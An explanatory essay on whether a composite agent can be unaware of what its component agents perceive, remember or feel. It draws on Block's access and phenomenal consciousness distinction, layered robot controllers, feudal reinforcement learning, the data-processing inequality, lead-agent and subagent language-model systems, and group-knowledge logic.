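# Can a composite agent be unaware of the experiences of its own component agents?

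## What the question asks

A composite agent is an agent whose parts include other agents. A company consists of employees, a state consists of officials and citizens, and a robot may consist of several controllers that each sense, learn and act. People readily say that such a whole knows, remembers or wants something, and they say the same of its parts, but it is less clear how the two kinds of claim are related. A clerk may remember a complaint that her company has, in some sense, forgotten. She may also be miserable while the company is not miserable and does not register that she is.

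Whether a whole can be unaware of what its parts perceive, remember and feel is several questions, because "unaware" and "the whole" each have more than one meaning. The tools for separating these questions come from AI engineering, the philosophy of mind, and a small body of work on agents made of agents.

### Agents, percepts and memory

*Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the engineering definition of an agent as anything that acts in an environment. Its examples include a person, a worm, a lamp and a corporation. An agent has a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or bumps into percepts. The controller receives the percepts and issues commands, which the body turns into actions. A percept is whatever reaches the controller at a given moment, which can be much less than what reaches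 the sensors. For example, a camera records a grid of brightness values, but the controller may receive only the positions of some orange dots. Some actions bypass the controller, such as human reflexes or a robot stopping when someone presses its stop button.

No agent can consult its whole past. It has only its current percepts and what it has retained, which the textbook calls its memory or belief state. If *s* is the memory at time *t* and *p* is the percept at that time, then remember(*s*, *p*) is the next memory and command(*s*, *p*) is the agent's command. Nothing else affects what the agent does, so it loses anything that the remember function drops.

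However, an agent can lose its record of an event and still be affected by the event. In one of the textbook's examples, a program buys toilet paper for a household and stocks up when the price falls below 90 per cent of the recent average. A simple version stores a single number as its estimate of that average, and each day moves the number one-twentieth of the way towards the new price. A price from forty days ago still makes up about 0.6 per cent of the number, so it has a small influence on the decision about today's order. But the program cannot recover that price or determine that it was unusually high. Memory in the broad sense includes both records that an agent can look up and settings that past events have adjusted.

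### When several agents make up one

*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section from an earlier edition of the same textbook, points out that an agent's environment may include other agents. So being in the same place is not enough to make several agents a composite agent. Shoppers in a mall, for example, are agents in each other's environments, but some further condition must hold before they count as parts of a larger agent.

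Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what that something is. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he instead uses a working test drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can predict from physical laws (the physical stance), from what the thing is designed to do (the design stance), or from beliefs and desires attributed to it, assuming it acts sensibly given them (the intentional stance). Kulveit looks for systems where the intentional stance is useful on at least two layers at once, so that it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as having goals and beliefs.

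His piece is an edited conversation with the language model Claude, which supplied a contrast between a crowd and a corporation that he accepted. An observer can better predict a crowd in a mall from the purposes of individual shoppers and the physical dynamics of crowds, and attributing an aim to the crowd adds nothing. But a corporation's strategy and its beliefs about the market help an observer predict that it will cut prices, even if the observer has never heard of anyone on its staff. It is still useful to model the staff as people with their own aims, some of which the corporation does not share. The corporation is therefore a composite agent, and its employees are its component agents.

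The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit helps to lead in Prague, gives social movements and their followers as another example. It also describes struggles between a team and its company, which are both composites of individual people and compete for those people's loyalty. A component of one agent can thus be a composite itself. When a commenter asked whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are what matter, Kulveit answered that being the larger agent has nothing to do with power, and gave a university's Tea Appreciation Society as an example of a whole with some agency, but not much.

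A weakness of this test is that what is useful depends on who is predicting what. A commenter on the Prague group's announcement considers a neural network with three layers that learns from rewards. One can describe it as one agent with three layers or as three agents that pass messages, and the learning process is exactly the same under either description. The second description becomes more useful if each layer specialises in a different task. *A Phylogeny of Agents* makes a similar observation about a fully automated firm staffed by AI systems. An observer could treat the same firm as any of three different kinds of agent: a market, a system for prediction or a single maximiser of some quantity.

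A more serious limit for this question is that the test doesn't show whether a system feels anything. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett says that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. *Decomposing Agency* uses the same idea of agency and gives both cats and countries as examples, but many people who are sure that a cat can be in pain would hesitate to say the same of a country. A whole and its parts can therefore all pass the test whether there are experiences at both levels, at only one, or at neither. Asking what a whole is unaware of requires a concept that the intentional stance does not supply.

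### Experience and access

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of the word "consciousness" in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). One is phenomenal consciousness, which for Block is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. He says he can define this only circularly, so he points to examples, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and having a pain.

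Block defines a state as access conscious when its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. He treats speech as the least important of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* interprets "poised" as a disposition, so information can be accessible while nobody is using it, as a phone number is to someone who could recite it if asked.

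Block compares the undivided word to "degree of heat", a seventeenth-century notion that experimenters in Florence measured in two ways. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter than A when they measured how much ice a source melted in a given time. Using one term for both temperature and heat led to paradoxes, and using "aware" causes the same kind of problem.

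*How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block 1996) considers whether either kind of consciousness can occur without the other. Most people have at some point noticed that a refrigerator has just gone quiet, and felt that they had been hearing it all along. One explanation is that they did experience the hum but paid it too little attention for the experience to be available to thought or speech, which would be experience without access. Block allows that other explanations may be right, including one on which experience and access always increase and decrease together. For access without experience, he cites a patient, reported by Hartmann and colleagues, who regards himself as blind but reads single words shown in the upper right of his visual field. Asked how he does it, the man says "it clicks" and denies seeing anything. These cases are disputable, but they establish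 that the two notions differ and that it takes evidence to show that they pick out the same thing in the brain.

Not everyone accepts the division. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, and a functionalist may expect experience to turn out to be some form of access. Block himself calls access a good candidate for such a reduction. On this view, a part's experience would have to be closely tied to the uses that some system can make of it.

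For agents made of agents, the most important feature of access is that it is always access *for* some system. The same information can be available to one component's reasoning and unavailable to another's. On Block's account, phenomenal consciousness is not relative in this way. He mentions the possibility that subsystems of a person, such as the two hemispheres of the brain, have their own experiences, and that some of these subsystems lack the machinery for reasoning or report. Nothing would have access to the experiences of those subsystems unless a better-equipped system could reach them.

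### Influence is not access

Information can change what an agent does without being accessible to it. The standard example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they reliably guess right when an experimenter makes them say whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block does not count this as access, because the patient cannot use the line's direction as a premise until he hears his own guess and believes it, and he does not act on it unprompted. Block acknowledges that access comes in degrees and kinds, and that he chose the notion he needed for his argument.

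The same thing happens in undamaged brains. If someone counts the vowels in a list of words, she may later be unable to recognise any of the words or even to guess above chance which ones she saw. Yet when asked to complete "rea-" in any way she likes, she is more likely to write "reason" if it was on the list. A speaker may also raise her voice over the hum of the refrigerator without having noticed it. Similarly, the household program's forty-day-old price affects the order, though the program has no way to consult it.

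Block uses a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter to sketch how blindsight could arise. A specialised module for spatial information has lost its connection to the executive system, which reasons and reports, but is still directly connected to the systems that produce responses. Block says this explanation is speculative, but an agent with components can easily have the same structure. One component acts on its information and changes the behaviour of the whole, while the component that plans and speaks for the whole receives none of that information. A change in the whole's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the whole has access to the component's information. Better evidence would be that the whole could use the information in an unrelated problem or state it when asked.

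### What "unaware" can mean

When someone says that a composite is unaware of its components' experiences, they may be making any of these claims:

- *No access.* The information in the components' percepts, memories and feelings is not available for the composite's reasoning, choice of action or report.
- *No sharing.* The components' experiences are not also experiences of the composite. There is something it is like for the part, and that is no portion of what it is like for the whole, if it is like anything for the whole.
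- *No knowledge.* The composite does not know that its components have experiences at all.

It is tempting to slide from lack of access to the other two, and neither step is valid.

If Block's explanation of the refrigerator is correct, and the part of the brain that processes sound is itself a subject of experience, then the hum is an experience of that part. Could the person share this experience without having access to it? An old idea about privacy, that nobody else can have my experiences in the way that I have them, seems to rule this out. The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues in *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?* that "nobody else" is ambiguous. If it means nobody who is not identical with me, then my own parts cannot have my experiences. If it means nobody who is wholly separate from me, then my experiences can literally belong to my parts as well, and theirs to me. Under this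 looser reading, the person undergoes the hum together with the part but still cannot think or speak about it. There is a large dispute over whether the looser reading is true, but the case requires only that it be coherent.

A more everyday example shows how an agent can know that its components have experiences without having access to a particular one. A firm might base its sick-leave rules, chair budget and limits on night shifts on the premise that its workers get tired and feel pain. If a packer has a headache and tells no one, that headache can't inform anything the firm decides or reports, but the firm still knows, as well as a firm can know anything, that its workers have headaches.

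We can just as easily imagine a composite agent having access to a component's experience without sharing it. If the packer reports a headache on a form and a supervisor changes the rota, the information has influenced the firm's decisions, but nobody would infer from this that the firm feels a headache.

### Which thing is the whole?

"The composite" may not stand for something definite, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. Suppose a delivery robot has a planner that chooses routes and a separate controller that moves the legs. The controller learns from every slip to place the feet differently on smooth floors, but the planner never registers the slips.

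Whether the robot is unaware of the slips depends on what "the robot" means. It could mean the planner, the top controller that plans and commands for the whole, since it is natural to identify an agent with the part that does its planning. *Hierarchical Control* describes a layered design in which each layer treats everything beneath it as a kind of body, receiving simplified percepts from it and sending it orders. If the robot is the planner, it has no access to the slips. But the planner is only one component, so this shows only that one part of the robot lacks information that another part has, which is unsurprising.

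The other obvious candidate is the whole physical system, including the legs, motors and planner. It contains the effects of the slips, since the adjusted settings are stored in its hardware. By the textbook's definition, those settings are part of its memory, because they are retained from the past and shape the motor commands. So the robot remembers how to walk on smooth floors, and "the robot has no trace of the slips" is false of the whole system, though true of the planner.

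Containment is easy to satisfy, however. A company that includes its staff contains everything in their heads, including what each of them had for breakfast, but it would be odd to conclude that a company is never ignorant of anything its staff know. The robot's settings guide its feet, so in Block's terms they have influence. But the robot cannot use them as premises when it chooses between a tiled corridor and a carpeted one, because the component that chooses never receives them. Access comes in degrees, so someone could call this access, but the settings are available only for walking.

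An observer who follows the intentional stance is instead asking about the collective as it appears in a description that predicts its behaviour well. If she sees the robot shorten its steps on tiles, she may attribute to it the belief that tiles are slippery, and her predictions about its gait will come true. She may also predict that it will avoid the tiled corridor when the carpeted one is equally short, but if the planner picks at random, she will be wrong about half the time. She could fix this by attributing the belief to the legs but not the planner, but she would then be describing the parts instead of the whole. Whether the collective as described is aware of the slips may have no single answer until someone specifies which behaviour the description has to predict.

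Whether a composite agent can share a component's experience also depends on which candidate we take the composite to be. Nothing about the robot suggests that its leg controller feels anything, but suppose that a slip is unpleasant for it. The planner and the leg controller have no parts in common, so the planner cannot have that experience on either of Roelofs's readings of privacy. The physical whole includes the leg controller, so it could have the experience on the looser reading, but not on the strict one. The observer's success in predicting the collective she describes gives her no reason to think that it has any experiences, its own or anybody else's.

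## How layered systems keep information from the top

Engineers often divide a robot's controller into layers and want each layer to pass up much less than it receives, so a planner that never registers a slip can be working as designed. The alternative to layers is one perception system that describes the world in full to one reasoning engine, which then commands the motors. *Hierarchical Control* explains that this works poorly because reasoning about distant goals is slow, and a robot that is about to hit a wall can't wait for it. It's also unclear whether any single description of the world would suit every use a robot has for one.

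### A layer and its virtual body

Because each layer treats those below it as its body, it can use the same remember and command functions as a simple agent, except that both now also depend on the command from above. A further function, tell, produces the percept that goes up. If *s* is the layer's memory, *p* the percept from below and *c* the command from above, then:

- remember(*s*, *p*, *c*) is the layer's next memory.
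- command(*s*, *p*, *c*) is its command to the layer below.
- tell(*s*, *p*, *c*) is its percept for the layer above.

The layer above gets only the output of *tell*. A lower layer can react to something within a fraction of a second, and even remember it, without passing any of this up.

The textbook's delivery robot has wheels, a position sensor, and a single whisker that detects any obstacle it touches, but no map. The lowest layer steers and reports the robot's position, its direction, and whether the whisker is touching anything. The middle layer directs the robot toward a pair of coordinates and turns it left whenever the whisker touches something. The top layer stores a list of named places. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and commands the middle layer to go there within 200 steps. The only information it gets back is whether the robot arrived.

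In a simulated run with four stops, this robot gets around two obstacles that its top layer has no way to represent. The top layer's only evidence of an obstacle would be the robot's failure to reach a stop in time, but the published program removes each stop from the list and moves on to the next whether or not the robot got there. So a system's top layer can fail to use information it receives, in addition to not receiving information that its components have.

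The middle layer also lacks information, since it works with coordinates and has no names for places. Which details can be left out depends on the job. If the places on the list could move, the lower layers would have to report where those places were, and tell would need to pass on more.

In some designs, the lower levels send no reports to the top. Eskridge and Hougen, in *State and Action Abstraction in the Development of Agent Controllers*, describe an agent with one behaviour that steers towards a goal and another that avoids collisions. An upper controller decides how much weight each behaviour gets. It uses information about how soon a collision might happen and whether the obstacle is ahead or to the side, but not whether it is on the left or the right. The collision-avoiding behaviour needs that last detail, because without it the agent might turn into the obstacle. Each controller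 gets its own simplified view of the situation, so the upper one can work without messages from the lower ones. When the agent swerves right to avoid an obstacle on its left, the obstacle's side has guided the whole agent's movement, even though the top controller never had that information.

An older design, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, arranges simple modules in layers. According to *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence (BBAI)* (Bryson, 2005), the modules cannot access each other's internal state, but they can monitor or alter each other's inputs and outputs. A higher layer can therefore overrule a lower one without access to how the lower one arrived at its output.

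### Why hiding makes learning easier

A hierarchy can also learn, and keeping its members ignorant can help. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward. One common method, Q-learning, stores a Q value for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action there. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy of Q-learners on the model of a feudal estate. Managers set tasks for sub-managers, reward or punish them, and answer to managers of their own, while only the lowest level acts on the world.

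Under *reward hiding*, one of the design's two rules, a manager rewards a sub-manager for doing what it was told, whether or not this served the manager's own goal. A sub-manager that fails at its task gets no reward, even if its mistake happens to achieve the manager's goal. This lets sub-managers learn while their managers are still setting poor tasks, so the lower levels can become competent before the whole system has ever reached its goal.

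Under *information hiding*, a manager knows the state of the system only in as much detail as it needs to choose between tasks. Its sub-managers don't know what task it has received from above. The manager doesn't know what choices they made in carrying out an order, but it does need to know whether they completed the task and roughly how much effort this took.

Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze with a hidden goal. Their illustration divides an eight-by-eight grid into quarters, each quarter into four blocks and each block into four squares. A manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. The top manager has to distinguish only four quarters, although the grid has 64 squares. A manager in charge of one block faces 20 situations, one for each combination of its four squares and the five orders it might receive. If it also had to track which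 of five orders its own manager was working under, it could face 100. It would then meet each situation less often and have to learn much the same thing several times. Dayan and Hinton point out that if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original one.

In a larger maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because many of its low-level moves didn't carry out the orders from higher levels. It then learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton caution that they made little effort to tune either system, so the size of its advantage is unreliable. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since the system could select another part of the maze to search and go straight there.

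Hiding information also led to worse decisions. At one square the trained system moved north when south would have been better, because of how the designers had divided up the space. A more serious problem arises when the effect of an order depends on details that the manager can't see. Suppose a wall runs through the middle of a quarter. "Go east" may be easy to carry out on one side of the wall and hard on the other, but the top manager can't distinguish the two positions. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem insoluble at the higher levels.

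### A skill without an episode

When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system first had to learn to stop searching the old location, but it did not have to relearn the maze. Its low-level Q values contained what Dayan and Hinton call an implicit knowledge of how to get around, including efficient ways to make moves it had not used to reach the old goal.

Suppose that early in training the agent spent forty steps blundering along a wall. Each step adjusted a few low-level numbers, and because of those adjustments the agent now goes around. The top manager benefits whenever it orders a move past that wall. It can't recall the forty steps, though, and neither can the sub-manager that took them, because a Q value is a running estimate and doesn't list the events that shaped it. Like the household program's price from forty days ago, the episode still has an influence, but no part of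 the system has access to it. If "experience" means what happened to a component, that experience has survived as a skill of the whole. (None of this suggests that a sub-manager felt anything.)

The top manager may still learn something indirectly, because it has to be told how long its orders take to carry out. If moving east from one quarter regularly takes thirty steps and moving east from another takes eight, it can learn to prefer the shorter move. It would then have access to the fact that one route is slow, but not to the fact that a wall makes it slow. Similarly, the planner of a walking robot could learn from journey times alone to avoid a slippery corridor. But the top manager doesn't learn even this much from some failures. In the maze program, a manager updates its Q values only when all the levels below it have carried out their orders, so its estimates don't change when a failed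 attempt takes the agent somewhere else.

### How much a message can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what the top controller can learn from a component. Call the component's percept *X*, the message it sends *M*, and the resulting state of the top controller *Z*. The entropy *H*(*M*) is the average uncertainty about the message before it arrives, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the average amount by which learning *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *Z* depends on *X* only by way of *M*, then

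*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*M*) ≤ *H*(*M*).

The left-hand part is known as the data-processing inequality. To see why it holds, split the information that *M* and *Z* together carry about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*M*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*M*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*M*|*Z*).

The term *I*(*X*;*Z*|*M*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* once the message is known. It is zero because *Z* depends on *X* only through the message. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*;*Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*;*M*). The right-hand part of the limit follows from the definition *I*(*X*;*M*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M*|*X*), because *H*(*M*|*X*) can't be negative either.

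Suppose the walking robot's leg controller distinguishes eight kinds of footing, such as dry tile, wet tile, carpet and ice, and that all eight are equally likely. The footing then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The controller sends the planner an alarm for wet tile and ice, and sends nothing for the other six. The probability of an alarm is one in four, so the entropy of the message is

*H*(*M*) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

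About 2.19 of the 3 bits never reach the planner. After an alarm, two footings are still possible, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Silence rules out only wet tile and ice, so six footings remain, which leaves about 2.58 bits. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is about 2.19 bits.

The feet may respond differently to each of the eight footings. All 3 bits then influence the robot's gait, but at most 0.81 bits are accessible for choosing its route.

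Whether the missing bits matter depends on the planner's task. If the planner only has to keep the robot off dangerous floors, the alarm gives it all it needs from the leg controller. But if it also has to ask a caretaker for a mop or a bag of salt, the alarm doesn't help it choose, because it doesn't distinguish water from ice. Layering by itself doesn't cause the loss. A leg controller with eight different signals could pass on all 3 bits, and one that sends a sequence of alarms over a long walk could pass on more than 0.81 bits in total.

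The limit also assumes that the planner has no other source. A planner with a camera, or one that chose the icy path and remembers doing so, knows something about the footing before any alarm arrives. In that case *Z* does not depend on *X* only through *M*, and the calculation covers only what the alarm adds. (Markov blankets, which some theorists use to mark where one agent ends and another begins, rest on a similar assumption of conditional independence.)

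### Lead agents and subagents

Many current AI systems have a hierarchy of this kind, made of language models. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a task among subagents, each with its own context window. The subagents search the web in parallel and condense what they find for the lead agent. The lead agent can also lose access to its own earlier work. If its context grows beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the system cuts the text short, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start.

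Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of its developer documentation covering models released in 2026, describes strict limits on what agents share. An ordinary subagent starts with its own instructions, its tools and a description of the task, but not the lead agent's conversation. Whatever it then reads or does stays in its own context, and it returns only its final message. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the lead agent's conversation, but it too returns only a final message. By default, there can be three layers of subagents below the main agent. A detail found in the lowest layer may therefore have to be included in three successive final messages to reach the main agent, which may then summarise again for the user.

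These systems keep detail from the lead agent because, as in the maze, the top level works better without it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends giving a subagent any side task that would fill the main conversation with logs, search results or files that nobody will refer to again. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's methods, says that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The summary may still contain much of the useful information, since a long log may have only one line that matters.

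A subagent might read forty files of a program and learn from a comment that someone switched off a safety test in March. If it mentions the comment in its final message, the lead agent receives the information and can use it in anything it does next.

If the message leaves the comment out, the system may still contain it. Anthropic's software stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file from the main conversation. A developer's program can resume the subagent with its earlier tool calls, results and reasoning intact, and ask it a further question. Two built-in subagents, which explore code and prepare plans, are exceptions because they run only once and return no identifier for resuming them. The lead agent could learn of the comment by having a subagent resumed, but until it asks, it can't use the comment in its reasoning. It also has no particular reason to ask, because a summary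 that omits the comment gives no sign that anything is missing.

The software deletes transcripts after a cleanup period. Another subagent could then still open the same file and find the comment again, but the first subagent's interpretation of the comment would be lost unless that subagent had written it down elsewhere. A transcript also records only text, not the activity inside the network while the subagent was reading, although running the same model on the same text should reproduce much of that activity.

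Completing a task doesn't retrain a subagent's model, so it leaves no skill behind, though a record of the task may stay on file for some time. Unless the developer has given the subagents a shared memory, the next one starts without anything the last one learned. This is almost the reverse of what happens in the maze, where the sub-managers keep a skill and lose the episodes.

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) reports that one subagent wrote about this situation while browsing a social platform for AI agents. It said that its curiosity about the posts "will exist only in log files" once it had reported back. Jeong treats this as a loss of experience by design. That is roughly accurate as a description of the software, but a model trained on human writing could produce such a passage whether or not it had any curiosity to lose, and Jeong offers no test to distinguish the two cases.

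### What the handover costs

It is harder to say how much a lead agent loses by relying on summaries. Anthropic's research system, in which one of its stronger models leads a team of cheaper ones, did 90.2 per cent better than the stronger model alone on the company's internal test. But systems with several agents used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, and on a separate public test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A team can therefore lose a good deal of information in its summaries and still do better than a single agent because it reads far more.

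Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove this advantage by giving one agent and several agents the same number of thinking tokens. They start from the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents derive from it. Then *I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*), and the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. This is because an agent with the full context could write the same message to itself and then answer as the reader of that message would.

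Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that need several steps of reasoning about facts. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct across their models and question sets, against 37.6 per cent for agents working in sequence. This small gap has exceptions. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0 per cent as a sequence of agents and 60.0 per cent as a single agent, although Tran and Kiela found that the thinking budget was hard to enforce on Gemini models, which could inflate the teams' scores. With only 100 tokens the teams did better on average, but Tran and Kiela discount this because neither arrangement produced useful reasoning at that length. The scores measure the overall performance of each arrangement, so they don't isolate the effect of information lost in messages between agents.

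*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) stresses that the theoretical result also assumes an agent gets as much out of a long context as out of a short one. When Tran and Kiela corrupted the context heavily, by masking or replacing parts of it, the single agent lost its advantage and the team did better. *PACE* (2026) adds that some tasks call for separate contexts or for tools running in parallel, and the comparison doesn't settle those cases. So a lead agent may know less than its subagents have read and still answer better than if it had read everything itself.

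*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) notes that most earlier work reported accuracy, speed and cost for whole systems and overlooked the channel between agents. Chu and Shen (2026) measured that channel directly in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the shop delivered. Together they have enough information to tell whether the order is right, and theories of group knowledge usually start from such pooled information. But if each agent reports only the probability that the order is right, both will correctly say 50 per cent whatever they have seen, so the one bit of information needed to answer the question is lost.

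In a more complicated version, one agent saw a customer's requirements and the other saw a product's specifications. Combining their probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases for each of three language models. When a fixed rule forwarded the underlying facts to a model instead, the model got all 60 right. For two of the three models, every probability report was exact, so the 16 errors came from the form of the report, not from mistakes by the agents. A very short report can still be enough if it suits the question. When three agents had independent readings of a machine's condition, combining their probabilities gave the exact answer every time.

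But the subagent may not know the question. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a repair manual and had to answer a query about an error code using messages of at most 64 tokens. When it wasn't told the code, it sent as many entries as would fit, and the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent named the code first, all 100 were right. Writing the entries more compactly removed the difference for manuals of up to 64 entries, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. Anthropic ran into a related problem when its subagents were given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One looked into a car-chip crisis in 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

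Even when one model received an entire manual of 1,024 entries, it answered only 22 of 25 queries correctly, though it got all 25 when it had more room to reason. All of these tasks were artificial and the messages had a fixed form, so 44 out of 60 is not an estimate of how much a subagent's written summary loses. It does show that a component can report honestly and accurately and still leave out what the whole needed.

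A single language model also has a gap between what it processes and what it can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines patterns of internal activity that dispose a model to say a particular word now or later. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, these patterns made up a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation of a concept, but they had most of the effect on what it reported. The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and then swapped in the representation of another one. Swapping the small reportable part brought the new sport into the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent. The model could also continue a story correctly in the past tense without the word "past" appearing among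 the reportable patterns, though it did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. Information therefore seems to affect the model's output without entering the reportable patterns, but the unreported activity doesn't belong to component agents. The researchers found no obviously separable processors in the model, and the patterns are directions in one shared space of activity, with no percepts or actions of their own.

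## When a group knows what its members know

Questions about access are easier to study in groups of people, because hardly anyone doubts that the members have experiences. We don't know whether a leg controller or a language model feels anything, but a nurse at the end of a double shift is tired and knows it. It is unclear, though, whether her tiredness can inform anything her hospital decides or reports.

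Suppose all five nurses on a ward are exhausted, and each hides it because she believes the other four are coping. Each nurse knows she is exhausted, but none knows that all five are. Whether the ward as a group knows this depends on what it takes for a group to know something, and logicians have several definitions.

### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, represents what someone knows by the possibilities she can rule out. A "world" is a complete way things could be, and an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that her information leaves open. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, defines three kinds of knowledge for a group:

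- *Everyone knows* a statement if each member knows it. (Some writers call this mutual knowledge.)
- A statement is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- A group has *distributed knowledge* of a statement if it is true in every world that no member can rule out.

Let *p* be "this parcel contains lithium batteries" and *q* be "this parcel must not go by air". Ana packed the parcel, so she knows *p*. Ben has never seen it, but he has read the airline's rules and knows that *p* implies *q*. There are four possible worlds:

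| World | Can Ana rule it out? | Can Ben rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* true | no | no |
| *p* true, *q* false | no | yes |
| *p* false, *q* true | yes | no |
| *p* false, *q* false | yes | no |

Ana doesn't know *q*, because she can't rule out the world where the parcel contains batteries but is allowed to go by air. Ben doesn't know *q* either, because for all he knows the parcel contains socks. Only the world in the top row is consistent with both people's information, and *q* is true there. Ana and Ben therefore have distributed knowledge that the parcel must not go by air, but it may still end up on the plane.

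Distributed knowledge is what someone could work out if she had all the members' information and reasoned perfectly. It is close to mere containment, in which a company counts as knowing whatever is in its employees' heads. The nurses have distributed knowledge that the whole ward is exhausted, even though none of them knows it individually, but that doesn't change the rota. If the hospital surveyed them, it would gain access to this fact and could hire a sixth nurse.

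If Ana mentions the batteries to Ben, and Ben decides how parcels travel, the firm can act on *q* even though only Ben knows it. So a group can have access to something that most of its members don't know. A group can also lack access to something all its members know. For example, everyone in a factory may know that a machine jams in hot weather, but the form used to plan maintenance may have no place to record it. Whether a group has access to information depends on whether it reaches the people and procedures that determine what the group does, and the number of members who know it is a poor guide to whether it does.

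Common knowledge is much harder to achieve. If Ana emails Ben about the batteries, she doesn't know that he has read the email. If he replies, he doesn't know that she has read the reply, and the same is true of each further confirmation. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of messages can produce common knowledge if any of them might get lost. Firms still send parcels by the right route, so a group can have access to a fact without common knowledge of it.

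### A view that no member holds

These definitions assume that a group's knowledge is built directly from what its members know. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can also have views of its own. For them, a group is an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. The group forms its views from its members' views through a procedure such as a vote, and the result can differ from what most members think.

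Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to close a loading bay. They vote on whether the floor has a deep crack, whether a deep crack would mean the bay must close, and whether the bay must close.

| | Is there a deep crack? | If so, must the bay close? | Must the bay close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | no |
| Eve | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

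Each member's views are consistent, but if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there is a deep crack, that a deep crack means the bay must close, and that the bay need not close. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, generalising a puzzle that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

The committee could vote only on the reasons and draw the conclusion from them. The bay would then close, although two of the three members think it should stay open. Or the committee could vote only on the conclusion, which would keep the bay open but leave no consistent set of majority-backed reasons to give. With more reasons, the committee could even close the bay against the judgment of all three members. If the bay must close only when three conditions all hold, and each member denies a different one, every condition passes by two votes to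 one, and a committee that reasons from those results will close the bay.

List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, count all members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. When the questions are logically connected, as they are here, no such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments. To be consistent, a group must sometimes let its answer to one question depend on how its members voted on others.

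K. Brad Wray objects that groups don't believe the verdicts they reach but accept them for practical purposes, as a lawyer may argue from the premise that her client is innocent without being convinced of it. This objection matters for whether groups have minds like ours. It matters less for access in Block's sense, since the committee can reason from its verdict, act on it and report it whether or not it believes it.

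The committee knows how its members voted, but the votes leave out a great deal. Carla may want the bay closed because she fell there last winter and has been afraid of it ever since. Her fear influences the decision, but if she doesn't mention it, the committee has only her three yes votes.

### Facts that never come up

Voting can also discard evidence that would have changed the result. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore knows two facts against the suspect and one in his favour, so all three would vote guilty. If they pooled their evidence, they would find three facts in his favour and two against. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

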